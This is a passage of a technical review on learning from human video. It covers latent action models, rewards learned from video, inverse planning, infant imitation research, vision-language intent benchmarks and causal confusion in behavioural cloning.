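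Their proposition is that, in the linear model, if the exogenous noise ξ′ varies in every direction of the observation space, then z depends on ξ′ in every solution that minimises the loss. The proof is by contradiction. Some of the variation due to ξ′ lies in the forward model's range, the set of changes it can produce from z. If z were independent of ξ′, that variation would remain as error. Replacing only the inverse model, so that z carries exactly the part of o′ − Ao that lies in the range, would remove the error there and leave the error elsewhere unchanged. The original solution therefore did not minimise the loss.

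The condition about every direction matters. When the hand in the earlier example moves more than the curtain, the code contains none of the curtain's motion, because the curtain never affects the number that records the hand. But a shaking camera or a passing shadow changes the pixels that show the hand, so a model cannot encode the hand without encoding some of the disturbance. Lee and colleagues consider the condition natural for large collections of web video. Taken literally, it is a strong condition, because many pictures have parts that hardly change, but in practice disturbances can leak into the code even if the theorem doesn't hold exactly.

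Researchers tested whether the codes in LAPA's latent action model capture movement alone by swapping frames between robots. They used pairs of recordings showing two robots, one real and one simulated, making the same movement. They gave the inverse model the current frame from the first robot's recording and the next frame from the second's, then passed the resulting code to the forward model along with the first robot's current frame. If the code had captured only the movement, the forward model would have drawn the first robot slightly further along. Instead, it drew something that looked like the second robot.

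Peak signal-to-noise ratio measured image quality, with a drop of 10 decibels (dB) meaning ten times the squared error. Compared with ordinary prediction, the swap lowered the match to the true next frame by 7.3 dB, or roughly five times the squared error. The match to the frame the code came from was only 1.9 dB below the model's score when it worked with the second robot throughout. Unfamiliarity with the simulated robots does not explain the result, since switching to them entirely lowered the score by just 1.4 dB.

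The test shows that z can encode a robot's appearance, which a code that captured only actions could not. But a robot never changes its body between two frames of a real video. The body did change in the swapped pair, so a model trained to encode changes arguably worked as intended. In a separate linear simulation with no such swap, Lee and colleagues made the exogenous state switch more often. The codes then varied more with the exogenous state and predicted the true actions less well.

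### Remedies

The most dependable remedy is to use some true action labels while the codes are being trained. Nikulin and colleagues had up to 128 labelled recordings out of 5,000, about 2.5%. Usually, these labels train only the decoder. Under that procedure, improving the architecture made the codes eight times better, measured by how accurately a simple linear model could predict the true actions from them, but the finished policy was still only slightly better than cloning from the labelled recordings alone. When the labels also guided the training of the codes, performance rose by a factor of 4.2 on average and reached 44% of the level of cloning with every action labelled. In Zhang and colleagues' linear simulation, labelling 1% of the data was enough to make the code represent the action instead of the noise.

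The method works much better with a few action labels, although it was designed to work without any. Needing a few is still acceptable where labels are scarce, but it may be impossible to get any for old footage of strangers.

Segmentation instead uses information about where the demonstrator is in the picture. In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) draw a box around the body in the first frame, and an existing segmentation model outlines the body in the rest of the video. The inverse and forward models still see the whole picture, but only errors on the body's pixels count towards the loss, so encoding the background no longer reduces it. Compared with LAPO, their method, MaskLAM, reduced the error in reading actions from the code by a factor of up to 3.51 and raised the policy's score by a factor of up to 4.97.

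The comparison covers several remedies on two sets of tasks with moving backgrounds, one with simulated bodies that run and walk and the other with a robot arm that handles objects. An action error of 1 means that predicting the action from the code is no better than guessing the average action.

| Added information | Action error, moving bodies | Score as share of expert's, moving bodies | Success as share of expert's, robot arm |
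|---|---|---|---|
| None (LAPO) | 0.51 | 8% | 64% |
| Some true action labels (LAOM) | 0.22 | 57% | 78% |
| Optical flow (LAOF) | 0.51 | 9% | 58% |
| Separation into objects (LAPO-Slots) | 0.66 | 5% | 83% |
| Exact outline of the body (MaskLAM) | 0.21 | 38% | 84% |

MaskLAM scored 36% on the moving bodies when its outlines came from the segmentation model instead of the simulator. Labels and outlines gave almost the same action error on these bodies but very different scores, so a simple test of the codes is a poor guide to the final policy's performance.

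Optical flow estimates how each part of the picture moves, and existing software can compute it without action labels. Adding it as a training target did little or nothing in Fechner and colleagues' comparison, but Lee and colleagues found it the best of several remedies on one running task, where it raised the score from 5% of the maximum to 18%. The results may differ because Fechner and colleagues put moving videos in the background, while Lee and colleagues changed only colours and camera position. Lee and colleagues' theory requires a target that stays the same when the irrelevant part of the scene changes, but a moving background changes the flow. *GeoLAM* (2026) uses a related signal, geometric motion estimated by a pretrained model, and learns its codes entirely from human video.

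Several camera views can help separate the person's movement from the way it looks. The inverse model gets its code from one view, and the forward model uses that code to predict the next frame in another, so anything visible in only one view doesn't help the prediction. Lee and colleagues tested the general form of this idea on videos of real robots, with paired recordings that shared the movement but differed in irrelevant ways. The error in reading the robot's changes of position from the code fell from 0.42 to 0.36. Replacing raw pixels with features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model that responds less to background detail, reduced it to 0.32, and using true action labels reduced it to 0.12. All three methods stopped the forward model from drawing the swapped frame.

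Those figures leave out the rotation of the robot's hand and the opening and closing of its gripper. None of the models, including the one trained with labels, predicted these better than a constant guess. The models were small and trained from scratch, so larger ones may do better, but knowing whether a hand closed on something is important for understanding what it was doing.

Another remedy is to guide the code with language. UniVLA, which Lee and colleagues describe, uses written task descriptions to favour changes that belong to the task. If the description is "put the cup in the sink", the cup's movement matters and the curtain's does not. This comes closer to the demonstrator's purpose than the other remedies, but only because someone has written that purpose down.

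*LAFP* (2026) describes one simpler measure against copying, from a method called CoMo. CoMo gives the inverse model the difference between the two frames instead of the later frame, but that difference still includes the curtain's movement.

### What changed and what was meant

Even if one of these remedies worked perfectly and z contained only the demonstrator's effect on the scene, z would still leave out much of what a learner might want to know about the person.

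Failed attempts would be missing. Zhang and colleagues show that cropping the images in a suitable way during training forces C = −D in the linear model, which gives

z = D(o′ − o) = D(q + ε)

This makes the code mean the same thing in every scene. It also makes z zero whenever nothing changes, so this approach cannot detect a click on a dead button, and neither can a model that guesses labels.

The reasons for an action would also be missing. A person may lift a mug to drink from it, to wipe the table underneath or to hand it to a guest. If the first half-second looks the same, the code should be the same. That counts as a success in this research, since Lee and colleagues define a good latent action as one that is highly informative about the true action. The purpose usually becomes clear only over the following seconds or minutes, whereas LAPO's codes cover a single step and each of *WALA*'s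 clips covers about 1.6 seconds.

Some remedies may make purposes harder to recover. MaskLAM counts errors only on the demonstrator's body, and the mug may lie outside that outline. Fechner and colleagues let the models see the whole picture for this reason, but the loss still doesn't directly reward predicting what happens to the mug. Camera motion poses a similar problem in egocentric video. Lee and colleagues treat it as a nuisance because codes trained on such video tend to describe the camera instead of physical changes in the scene. It is a nuisance for a robot arm, but the camera moves because the wearer turned their head, and where someone looks is often a clue to what they want.

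The most awkward loss is information about the demonstrator's habits. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the forward model can learn to predict whatever the demonstrator reliably does in a given situation, so the code doesn't have to include it and may contain only the unpredictable part. As they made their simulated demonstrator more consistent, the code contained less information about its actions. They conclude that videos of experts may not be enough and recommend more varied, exploratory behaviour.

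That advice is sensible for training a robot but nearly backwards for learning about a person, because what someone does every time is some of the best evidence of what they like. Suppose a woman always hangs up her keys when she comes home. The forward model can predict this from the open door and the keys in her hand, just as it predicts that the door will swing shut behind her. The model's parameters still encode her habit, but nothing in them marks the habit as something she does and the door's movement as physics.

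## Can a model tell what the person in a video is trying to do?

A model can often tell what the person is trying to do if the person succeeds by a fairly direct route and somebody has already listed the possible goals. It is harder when the person takes a detour or fails.

Suppose a man wants tea. He opens the wrong cupboard, closes it, finds the tin in the next one and fills the pot. On another day the tin slips, the leaves spill on the floor, and the clip stops there. A model that has identified his goal should treat opening the wrong cupboard as incidental and the spill as something he didn't want.

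Researchers have mostly tried to infer a person's goal from video in three ways. They learn a reward function from the clip, use a model of how people plan to work backwards from the person's behavior to their goal, or ask a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text.

### Rewards learned from video

The classifier method of Torabi and colleagues rewards a learner for transitions that look like the demonstrator's. Training solves

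min_π max_D E_π[log D(s, s′)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, s′))]

where E_π averages over the learner's transitions and E_E over the demonstrator's. D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a transition came from the learner, and the learner's reward is −log D. Torabi and colleagues prove that this amounts to inverse reinforcement learning, because it produces the same transitions as first inferring a cost for each transition and then minimising it.

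That makes it tempting to read the classifier as a description of what the demonstrator was after. But the best possible classifier is

D(s, s′) = ρ_π(s, s′) / (ρ_π(s, s′) + ρ_E(s, s′))

where ρ_π and ρ_E are how often the learner and the demonstrator make that transition. Suppose opening the wrong cupboard accounts for 3% of the man's transitions and 1% of the learner's. Then D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. If the learner opens it as often as he does, D rises to 0.5 and the reward falls to 0.69, which is what every transition earns once the two match. So the learner earns extra for copying the detour until it copies it at the right rate, and after that the reward is flat and says nothing about any goal. Failures work the same way. If three clips in ten end with tea on the floor, a perfect imitator spills the tea three times in ten.

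Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, start from a picture of the finished task instead. They trained an image encoder φ, which turns each frame into a list of numbers, on Ego4D, a large collection of everyday egocentric video. With a goal picture g, the reward for moving from o to o′ is the reduction in distance to the goal:

R = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(o′) − φ(g)‖

Training applies a penalty of 1 for every frame that is not the goal, so a frame's value reflects how many steps remain. Ma and colleagues derived a training objective that doesn't include actions, which is why unlabelled video is enough.

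Using this reward and a standard planning method, robots completed about 30% of the test tasks, although the encoder was not trained on images of robots. With more search, they completed about 45%. With other image encoders, more search lowered the success rate, because it turned up actions that scored well without completing the task.

But VIP does not infer what anyone wants. When a robot uses it, a person supplies the goal picture. Training cuts videos into shorter clips and treats the last frame of each clip as the goal. If a clip ends just after the tin slips, tea on the floor becomes the goal and the fumbling beforehand counts as progress. This does little harm if the aim is only to learn how far apart two scenes are.

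Many later models estimate what percentage of a task is complete. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) traces them to early work on goal proximity and the order of frames. The simplest training label for frame t of a clip with T frames is t/T. If the person spends seconds 20 to 30 of a 50-second clip on the wrong cupboard, their labelled progress rises from 40% to 60% even though they achieve nothing in that time. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) objects to such labels because they force progress to rise throughout the clip, regardless of what happens.

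A score based on distance to the goal can count a useful move as a setback. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that backs away from an object to get a better grip. A time-based score can count this move as progress even when backing away serves no purpose. Some newer models write out the remaining steps of the task and then judge progress against them. These models can score the move correctly if the written steps include it, but if the steps are wrong, the models produce a smooth score for the wrong task.

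Training on failures should help. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses the stalls, setbacks and recoveries in failed robot attempts, and *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) offers a benchmark and a model for the same problem. Liang and colleagues describe another method, which plays parts of successful clips backwards and lowers the labels to match. In examples from *Robometer* (2026), predicted progress drops sharply after a robot spills something and levels off when the robot gets stuck.

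These models still need improvement. Liang and colleagues tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to identify the good ones. But their moment-to-moment scores depended more on how much of the attempt had elapsed than on the state of the task. None of the models signalled when the camera had missed the decisive moment. Liang and colleagues also cite work in which training a robot against a fixed learned reward raised its success rate but also increased the number of failures involving the wrong object.

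Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, do without a goal picture. Their method, VIPER, trains a video model to predict the next frame in recordings of experts. It then rewards the learner with

rₜ = ln p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ)

which is high when the learner's next frame is one the video model expects. Across 28 simulated tasks VIPER came close to expert performance. On the robot-arm tasks it even beat reinforcement learning with the true reward, which came too rarely to learn from easily. The experts were trained agents and motion planners rather than people, and the agents' videos came from their best episodes, so there was little failure to imitate.

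Likely behaviour and desired behaviour can differ. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A thousand flips will usually include about 600 heads, yet the single most likely sequence is all heads. Rewarding each flip by the log of its probability would give −0.51 per flip (ln 0.6) for always producing heads, but an average of −0.67 (0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) for behaving like the real coin. A learner that maximises this reward will therefore exaggerate whatever is most common. A bonus for exploring counteracts this, and without it the learner's behaviour collapsed.

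Other problems came from the videos themselves. Neighbouring frames in the robot arm videos were so alike that the video model predicted the arm would stay still, and the learner hardly moved it until the researchers used only every fourth frame. In the Pong recordings, the opponent's score was always zero, so the learner became erratic as soon as the opponent scored. Covering the scoreboard made the learner's play more stable.

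In the tea example, if most people in the videos try the wrong cupboard first, VIPER will reward a learner for doing the same and penalise it for going straight to the right one. The spill is arguably worse, because once the tin has slipped, a good video model assigns high probability to the leaves falling, and the frames of the accident can score well.

### Judging a robot's failures

A reward that is wrong about some clips can still help a robot. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) from ETH Zurich and the Technical University of Munich used models trained on human video to help robots correct their mistakes. The robots' average success rate on seven real tasks, such as putting socks in a drawer or taking a drink out of a microwave, rose from 40% to 81%.

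Three models were trained on about a million samples of human video. The policy proposes movements, the dynamics model predicts how each movement would change the scene, and the value model estimates how close the scene is to success. To make human and robot movements comparable, both were described by the position and angle of the wrist and how far the hand was closed. The dynamics and value models were then adapted to a robot's body using about 400 attempts the robot made on its own.

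When the robot fails, the method takes moments from the recording of that attempt. For each one, it finds a similar moment in a successful attempt and uses it to steer the policy towards several alternative movements. The dynamics model predicts the outcome of each movement, and the value model picks the best. The policy then trains on that movement instead of the one that failed. Each task had two rounds of this process, with 20 new attempts per round.

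The researchers checked the choices by putting a robot back into 30 failed situations. The highest-ranked correction led to success in 19 of them, the middle-ranked one in 10 and the lowest-ranked one in one. On the five tasks used for most comparisons, the full method succeeded in 85.3% of trials. This fell to 64.0% when a vision-language model chose the corrections, and to 52.0% without human video in the first stage of training. Replacing the human video with the same amount of robot data gave 61.3%. Each task had only 15 trials, but these gaps are large.

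The project page, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (2026), describes the improvement as happening "without human intervention". People did not correct the robot's movements, but they gave 25 demonstrations of each task, reset the scene after each attempt and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. Those judgements matter, because the value model trains on

Vₜ = γ^(T − t) × r_T

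where γ is slightly below 1, T is the last moment and r_T is 1 for success and −1 for failure. In a successful clip the value rises with time, so a wrong cupboard still earns credit. A failed clip gets negative values only because someone has marked it as a failure. Even then, the system wrongly treated 18% of the frames in eight irreversible failures as repairable.

These models learned a good deal from human video about how objects move and what getting closer to a result looks like, but the people running the experiment chose which results to aim for.

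### Working backwards from a plan

Inverse planning starts from the assumption that people choose actions that serve their goals reasonably well. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, asked which goal would make a person's movements most likely. By Bayes' rule,

P(g | path) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

Here P(g) is how plausible goal g was beforehand, and P(a | s, g), the demonstrator model, is the probability that someone with that goal would take action a in situation s.

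Suppose a woman enters a kitchen and is equally likely to want the fridge or the sink. The fridge is two squares ahead of her, with a counter in the square between. The sink is three squares to her left, on her side of the counter. She can get round the counter by walking two squares left, going forward past its end and coming back along the far side. On her side of it she can step left, right or forward, wherever nothing blocks her. Let the probability of each step halve for every extra square she would then have left to walk:

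P(a | s, g) ∝ 2^(−d)

where d is the shortest distance to g after the step.

She takes two steps left and then one forward, past the end of the counter. The inference about her goal depends on whether the counter has a gap straight in front of where she started. The table gives the probability that she wants the fridge.

| Her movement so far | Solid counter | Counter with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
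| One step left | 50% | 20% |
| Two steps left | 50% | 6% |
| Then one step past the end | 80% | 14% |

With a solid counter, going left is the best move for either goal, so the first two steps don't help distinguish the goals. With a gap, the first step left has a probability of 1/6 if she wants the fridge and 2/3 if she wants the sink. Each of the first two steps therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the sink by four. If she wanted the fridge but hadn't noticed the gap, the model will assign a high probability to the wrong goal for a while.

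A reward based on straight-line distance to the fridge would penalise the two left steps in both kitchens, whereas inverse planning treats a detour as informative only if the person had a better route. Inverse planning can also infer a goal from an unfinished action. If the phone rings as she passes the end of the solid counter and she turns back, the clip never shows her reaching anything, but her steps up to that point still make the fridge the better guess, at 80%.

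Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving through simple mazes and asked them to rate how likely each possible goal was. The ratings closely matched the probabilities their model gave for those goals. In the first experiment, the version of the model that allowed the figure's goal to change partway matched best.

The method needs a map, the person's actions and a list of goals, none of which come with a video. If the woman wanted the broom beside the fridge and nobody had listed the broom, the method would still divide 100% of the probability between the fridge and the sink. Burnwal and colleagues point out that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and a short list of goals at least avoids that problem. But according to *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026), the main practical obstacle is that the number of possible situations grows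 very quickly in realistic scenes.

The answer also depends on how careful the model assumes people are. If each extra square made a step ten times less likely instead of half as likely, one step left in the kitchen with the gap would cut the probability of the fridge to 1% rather than 20%.

### What infants do with failures and odd choices

Even before they can say much, children seem to understand at least some of what people are trying to do. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something, such as pull apart a toy dumbbell. When handed the toy, the infants completed the act about as often as infants who had seen the adult succeed, and much more often than infants who had seen the adult only handle the toy. A second experiment replaced the adult with a mechanical device whose pincers slipped off the dumbbell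 in the same way. Infants were about six times as likely to pull the toy apart after watching the person than after watching the device. Every reward method above would have difficulty inferring the goal from these failed attempts unless someone labeled the clips as failures or supplied a picture of the finished act.

*Re-enacting Intended Acts* (Bellagamba and Tomasello, 1999) found the same ability at 18 months but not at 12. It is less clear what the ability consists of. *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (Huang, Heyes and Charman, 2002) pointed out that a failed attempt draws attention to the relevant parts of a toy and often brings them close together. It found that showing infants only these cues, without any attempt, could prompt the same acts. Infants might therefore be working out what the toy does rather than what the adult wanted. The result with the mechanical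 device is some evidence against this, though infants may also attend differently to an unfamiliar machine than to a person.

In *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) had fourteen-month-olds watch an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands lay free on the table, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads, compared with 21% when she was holding a blanket around herself. The researchers suggested that the infants ignored the odd method when her busy hands explained it, but inferred that she had some reason for using her head when her hands were free.

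This result has been disputed more than Meltzoff's. Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues (2011), in *Imitation in Infancy*, argued that infants copy what they can match to their own movements. An infant has to lean on its hands to get its forehead down to the lamp, and only the adult whose hands were free had them on the table. The results across their five conditions favoured this explanation over the idea that infants judge efficiency. Beisert and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking "Rational Imitation" in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants. When they changed how eye-catching the surroundings were, the pattern reversed.

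Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), in *Beyond Rational Imitation*, still held that infants care about reasons but explained imitation differently. In their experiments, infants copied the odd act of using the forehead only when the adult had addressed them as if teaching. On this account, the infants treat the act as something the adult wants them to learn. People in archived videos are usually not teaching anybody, so a model learning from these videos cannot count on such cues.

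### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model doesn't need a map or a list of goals, because it has already learned a lot about what people usually do. But it is hard to tell whether a correct answer came from the video or from that general knowledge.

*IntentQA* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 16,297 questions about 4,303 videos of daily life. A typical question asks why a man pointed at a screen and offers five possible answers. The same action appears in different videos with different purposes, so recognising the action isn't enough. The paper's best system gave GPT-4 a written description of the video and another model's confidence in each answer. It scored 64.8%, compared with 78.5% for people. GPT-4 scored 54.6% with no information from the video, while random guessing would score 20%.

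Contrast sets tested how robust these scores were by replacing one wrong answer with a slightly altered copy of the right one. When the altered copy used a similar verb, the GPT-4 system's score fell to 59.7%, while people's fell only to 76.2%. That suggests people understand the meaning better, but some of the swaps are questionable. One question asks why a girl put her hands on the floor before standing up. The right answer is "support herself", and the system chose the altered one, "balance herself", though many people would accept either.

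The contrast sets can also make the correct answer easier to guess. When the altered copy changed only a person's gender, GPT-4 without the video improved from 54.6% to 57.1%, probably because it could infer that one of the two nearly identical answers was correct.

Later results on the main test are much better. Rahimi and colleagues trained a vision-language model with four billion parameters on IntentQA's training questions, and it scored 85.2% on the test questions, above the human figure. Human annotators decided which answers were right, and the model had thousands of examples of their decisions to learn from, so its score doesn't show that it understands people better than people do.

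Choosing a goal from a list is also easier than thinking of one. In Rahimi and colleagues' full method, one model suggests five goals and another chooses among them, much as inverse planning compares explanations. When they removed the answer options, the method's answers shared only about 19% of their wording with the reference answers, roughly the same as those of an untrained four-billion-parameter model. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the untrained model scored higher, 41 to 35. These measures are crude, since "making tea" and "preparing a hot drink" have no words in common, but neither result suggests human-level performance.

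Scores were lower on a broader test. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, wrote 8,000 questions about real-world clips and tested 27 models on them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57.3%. Eleven trained annotators averaged 90.6%, and the lowest scored 84.8%.

Most of that gap may have little to do with goals. The questions cover six subjects, including hidden objects and changes of viewpoint. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.5% on questions about actions and intentions, its second-best subject, but Gu and colleagues give no separate human score for it. They also classified 300 mistakes by three models. After weighting, only 7% came from connecting an action to the wrong goal, while 29% came from losing track of where things were and when, and 24% from confusing viewpoints. The models received 16 still frames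 per clip, which can easily miss a brief movement.

The models usually recognised the relevant objects and events. On simpler questions about the same frames, six of the seven models tested scored between 70% and 86%, at least 32 points higher than on the corresponding benchmark questions. Training a small model on extra examples about intentions raised its score on intention questions by 7.3 points, and training it on the same number of examples about physical change raised that score by 4.3 points.

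The 57.3% should not be taken as an estimate of what current large models can do, because the strongest models in this comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, date from 2025. Gu and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, to sort their questions into types but did not have it answer them. A small model has already passed the human score on IntentQA, so current large models can probably pick an ordinary, visible goal from a short list most of the time.

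Both tests also leave out much of what makes goals hard to infer. Gu and colleagues told annotators to reject questions that required speculating about private mental states. Rahimi and colleagues assume that the person is not deceiving anyone or pursuing a goal they cannot reach. Neither benchmark reports separate scores for clips in which the person fails, so we can't tell from the results how well these models infer the goal of a failed attempt, which Meltzoff's dumbbell experiment tested in toddlers.

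## When does an imitator act on the wrong cue?

A learner can know exactly what a person did and still act on the wrong cue. Behavioural cloning trains it to predict the person's action from the whole observation, and a video frame contains many details that the person ignored. Some of these details predict the person's actions very well. Relying on details that accompany the actions but do not cause them is called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard account.

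### The brake light

In their example, a car learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. One version is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Another is trained on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well in training, but only the version with the covered dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

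Some invented numbers show how little the recordings penalise this mistake. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, and every 20 seconds a pedestrian steps into the road for two seconds. The driver brakes exactly while the pedestrian is there. The light in each frame shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier. Each 20-second cycle then has 200 frames:

| Pedestrian in the road | Brake light | Frames | Driver |
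|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 19 | Brakes |
| Yes | Off | 1 | Brakes |
| No | On | 1 | Doesn't brake |
| No | Off | 179 | Doesn't brake |

The rule "brake when the light is on" is right in 198 of 200 frames, and it would score the same on new recordings of this driver. But a car that follows the rule never brakes, because the light is off when it sets out and only braking turns it on. The rule fits the recordings because the driver braked for the pedestrian, which turned the light on, and nobody does that once the learner is driving.

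De Haan and colleagues describe this situation with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Arrows run from the previous observation and action to every part of the current observation, but only some of those parts, including the pedestrian but not the light, have arrows to the driver's next action. The light still predicts braking because it and the pedestrian's position both depend on the previous observation and action.

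De Haan and colleagues want the learner to model p(A | do(X)), where A is the demonstrator's action and "do" means that somebody sets the observation X by hand instead of waiting for it to occur. In the example, p(brake | light on) is 19/20, or 95%. But p(brake | do(light on)) is only 20/200, or 10%, because a light that a mechanic switches on at random carries no information about pedestrians. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a model that gets these probabilities right for every observation must have the right graph.

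### Better predictions, worse driving

To test the idea, they trained expert players by reinforcement learning, recorded them, and used the recordings to train two clones of each expert with the same network design. The tasks were MountainCar (getting a weak car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, one clone also received the expert's previous action as an extra number, while the other received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, one clone received the screen with the previous action drawn on it as a symbol, while the other received the unaltered screen.

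The clones with the extra information earned less reward. They either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. Yet their error on held-out recordings was close to zero. In Pong, the clone that saw the symbol had lower held-out error than the other clone but played worse, so prediction error was a poor basis for choosing between them.

The researchers had added that cue themselves. For a more natural case, they reproduced results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game GTA V. The policies' input was an overhead view of the road, with or without the car's recent positions.

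| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied too much (±5.72 and ±2.55) to prove much alone, but the distances and interventions show the same pattern, so the history clearly made the policy perform worse. These figures don't show which part of the history the policy relied on, but a likely explanation is the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats its previous action.

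### Is this a mistake about causes?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that this is not confounding in the technical sense, which exists only when p(A | do(X)) differs from p(A | X). In de Haan and colleagues' experiments the learner's input included everything that mattered, so the two are equal. The 95% and the 10% in the car example differ only because both leave out the pedestrian. A learner that uses the pedestrian and the light together can get the right answer from the two odd frames in the table, one where the driver brakes for a pedestrian with the light off and one where the driver doesn't brake although the light is on. With unlimited recordings of every combination, and a model that can represent the driver's rule, cloning will find that rule.

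On this account, the failure is covariate shift, a distribution shift in the learner's inputs, and feedback makes it worse. The learner makes its few errors in situations that are rare in the recordings, but its actions then make those situations common. Spencer and colleagues concede that if there were a hidden cause, no quantity of recordings would be enough. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction. Cloning can match the expert when there are no unobserved confounders, but otherwise there is no guarantee that it will.

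Spencer and colleagues' mathematics seems right to me. Their account, unlike the causal one, also predicts that a misleading cue should stop doing harm once the data and training are good enough.

The evidence that adding the previous action harms an imitator is mixed. Spencer and colleagues repeated such experiments with stronger training and found no harm in MountainCar, where the clone scored −105.4 with the previous action and −107.8 without it (the expert scored −99.6). But when the previous action was added, a simulated walker's score fell from 5,349 to 4,451 and a four-legged robot's fell from 3,353 to 2,919, although both scores varied a lot. They did not report this comparison for Hopper or the Atari games, where de Haan and colleagues had found harm.

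Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, support the prediction more directly. They trained small networks on a toy version of the brake-light problem. A linear network could represent the correct rule but made no progress towards it in training. Networks with more layers learned the rule from the same recordings, and deeper ones learned it faster.

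They then trained game-playing policies with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to 7,000 hours of labelled human play. To see how far each policy relied on the screen rather than on past actions, they replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and measured how much its predictions changed. Larger models and larger datasets generally increased this reliance, except with the smallest dataset (30 million frames, or about 400 hours). However, the measure can't show whether a policy is using the right part of the picture, so a car that brakes in response to a dashboard light would still score well.

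Scale can't help at all if two cues never come apart. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, imagine someone teaching a robot to pick up a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl. Suppose the robot's actions are a linear function of what it sees, so that

U = YW

where each row of Y is an observation, each row of U is the action that went with it, and W holds the weights the robot has to learn. If the cup and the bowl always move together, there is some non-zero V for which YV = 0. The weights W + V then fit the demonstrations exactly as well as W does. "Reach for the cup" and "reach ten centimetres to the right of the bowl" are the same instruction until somebody moves the bowl, and a thousand more demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place won't separate them.

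Both accounts can describe this case. Spencer and colleagues would say that the learner will meet situations the demonstrator never visited, and de Haan and colleagues would say that the data don't determine the causal graph. Either way, the learner needs information that the recordings don't contain. The causal remedy is to find the misleading cue and remove it, whereas the covariate-shift remedy is to keep all the inputs and train for the situations the learner gets itself into. I'd remove a bowl that has nothing to do with the task, but past actions are harder to do without, because a policy often needs them to move smoothly.

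### Remedies that require acting or asking

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a policy for every candidate graph at once. If an observation has n parts, a graph G is a list of n ones and zeros that marks which parts may influence the action. The policy is

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

where f is a single neural network and X ⊙ G is the observation with every part marked zero blanked out. There are 2ⁿ possible graphs. For Pong, which they compressed to 30 features, that is over a billion, so training draws graphs at random instead of going through them all.

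The learner still has to find the right graph. It can play each episode with one graph, record the total reward, and use linear regression over many episodes to estimate which features help. In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, it raised the reward to that of a comparable policy that had never seen the planted symbol. The learner can instead ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies differ most. This took few questions in MountainCar and Hopper but did not work in the Atari games. Both methods depend on features that keep the cues separate. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed several cues, the results got worse.

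Working out the graph from the recordings would be much more convenient, so De Haan and colleagues tried a standard test of whether a feature still carries information about the action once the previous moment is known. In MountainCar, one true cause shared 0.707 bits of information with the action, and the misleading cue shared 0.654. After accounting for the previous moment, these figures fell to 0.019 and 0.027. The game's physics has no randomness, so the previous moment already determines the car's position, and the test rejects the real causes along with the false one.

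DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, asks the demonstrator what to do in situations the learner has reached, without looking for the misleading cue. If the learner drives towards a pedestrian with the brake light off, the demonstrator says to brake, and after enough such answers the wrong rule no longer fits the data. In theory, with an error rate of ε over T steps, this reduces the worst-case shortfall from T²ε to uTε, where u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause. But in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, DAgger needed hundreds of queries for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper.

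Spencer and colleagues propose replacing the demonstrator's answers with a simulator. Their method, ALICE, runs the learner in the simulator and gives each recorded situation the weight

ρ_learner(s) / ρ_demonstrator(s)

where ρ is how often each of them meets situation s. The car that never brakes would meet a pedestrian with the light off in 20 frames per cycle, whereas the driver met that combination in one. That frame therefore counts 20 times as much in the next round of training, and the frames with the light on count for nothing. The method fails if the demonstrator never visited a situation that the learner reaches, as with the cup and the bowl. Spencer and colleagues proved that the method works under certain conditions, but plain cloning did so well on the standard benchmarks that there was hardly any room to show a benefit.

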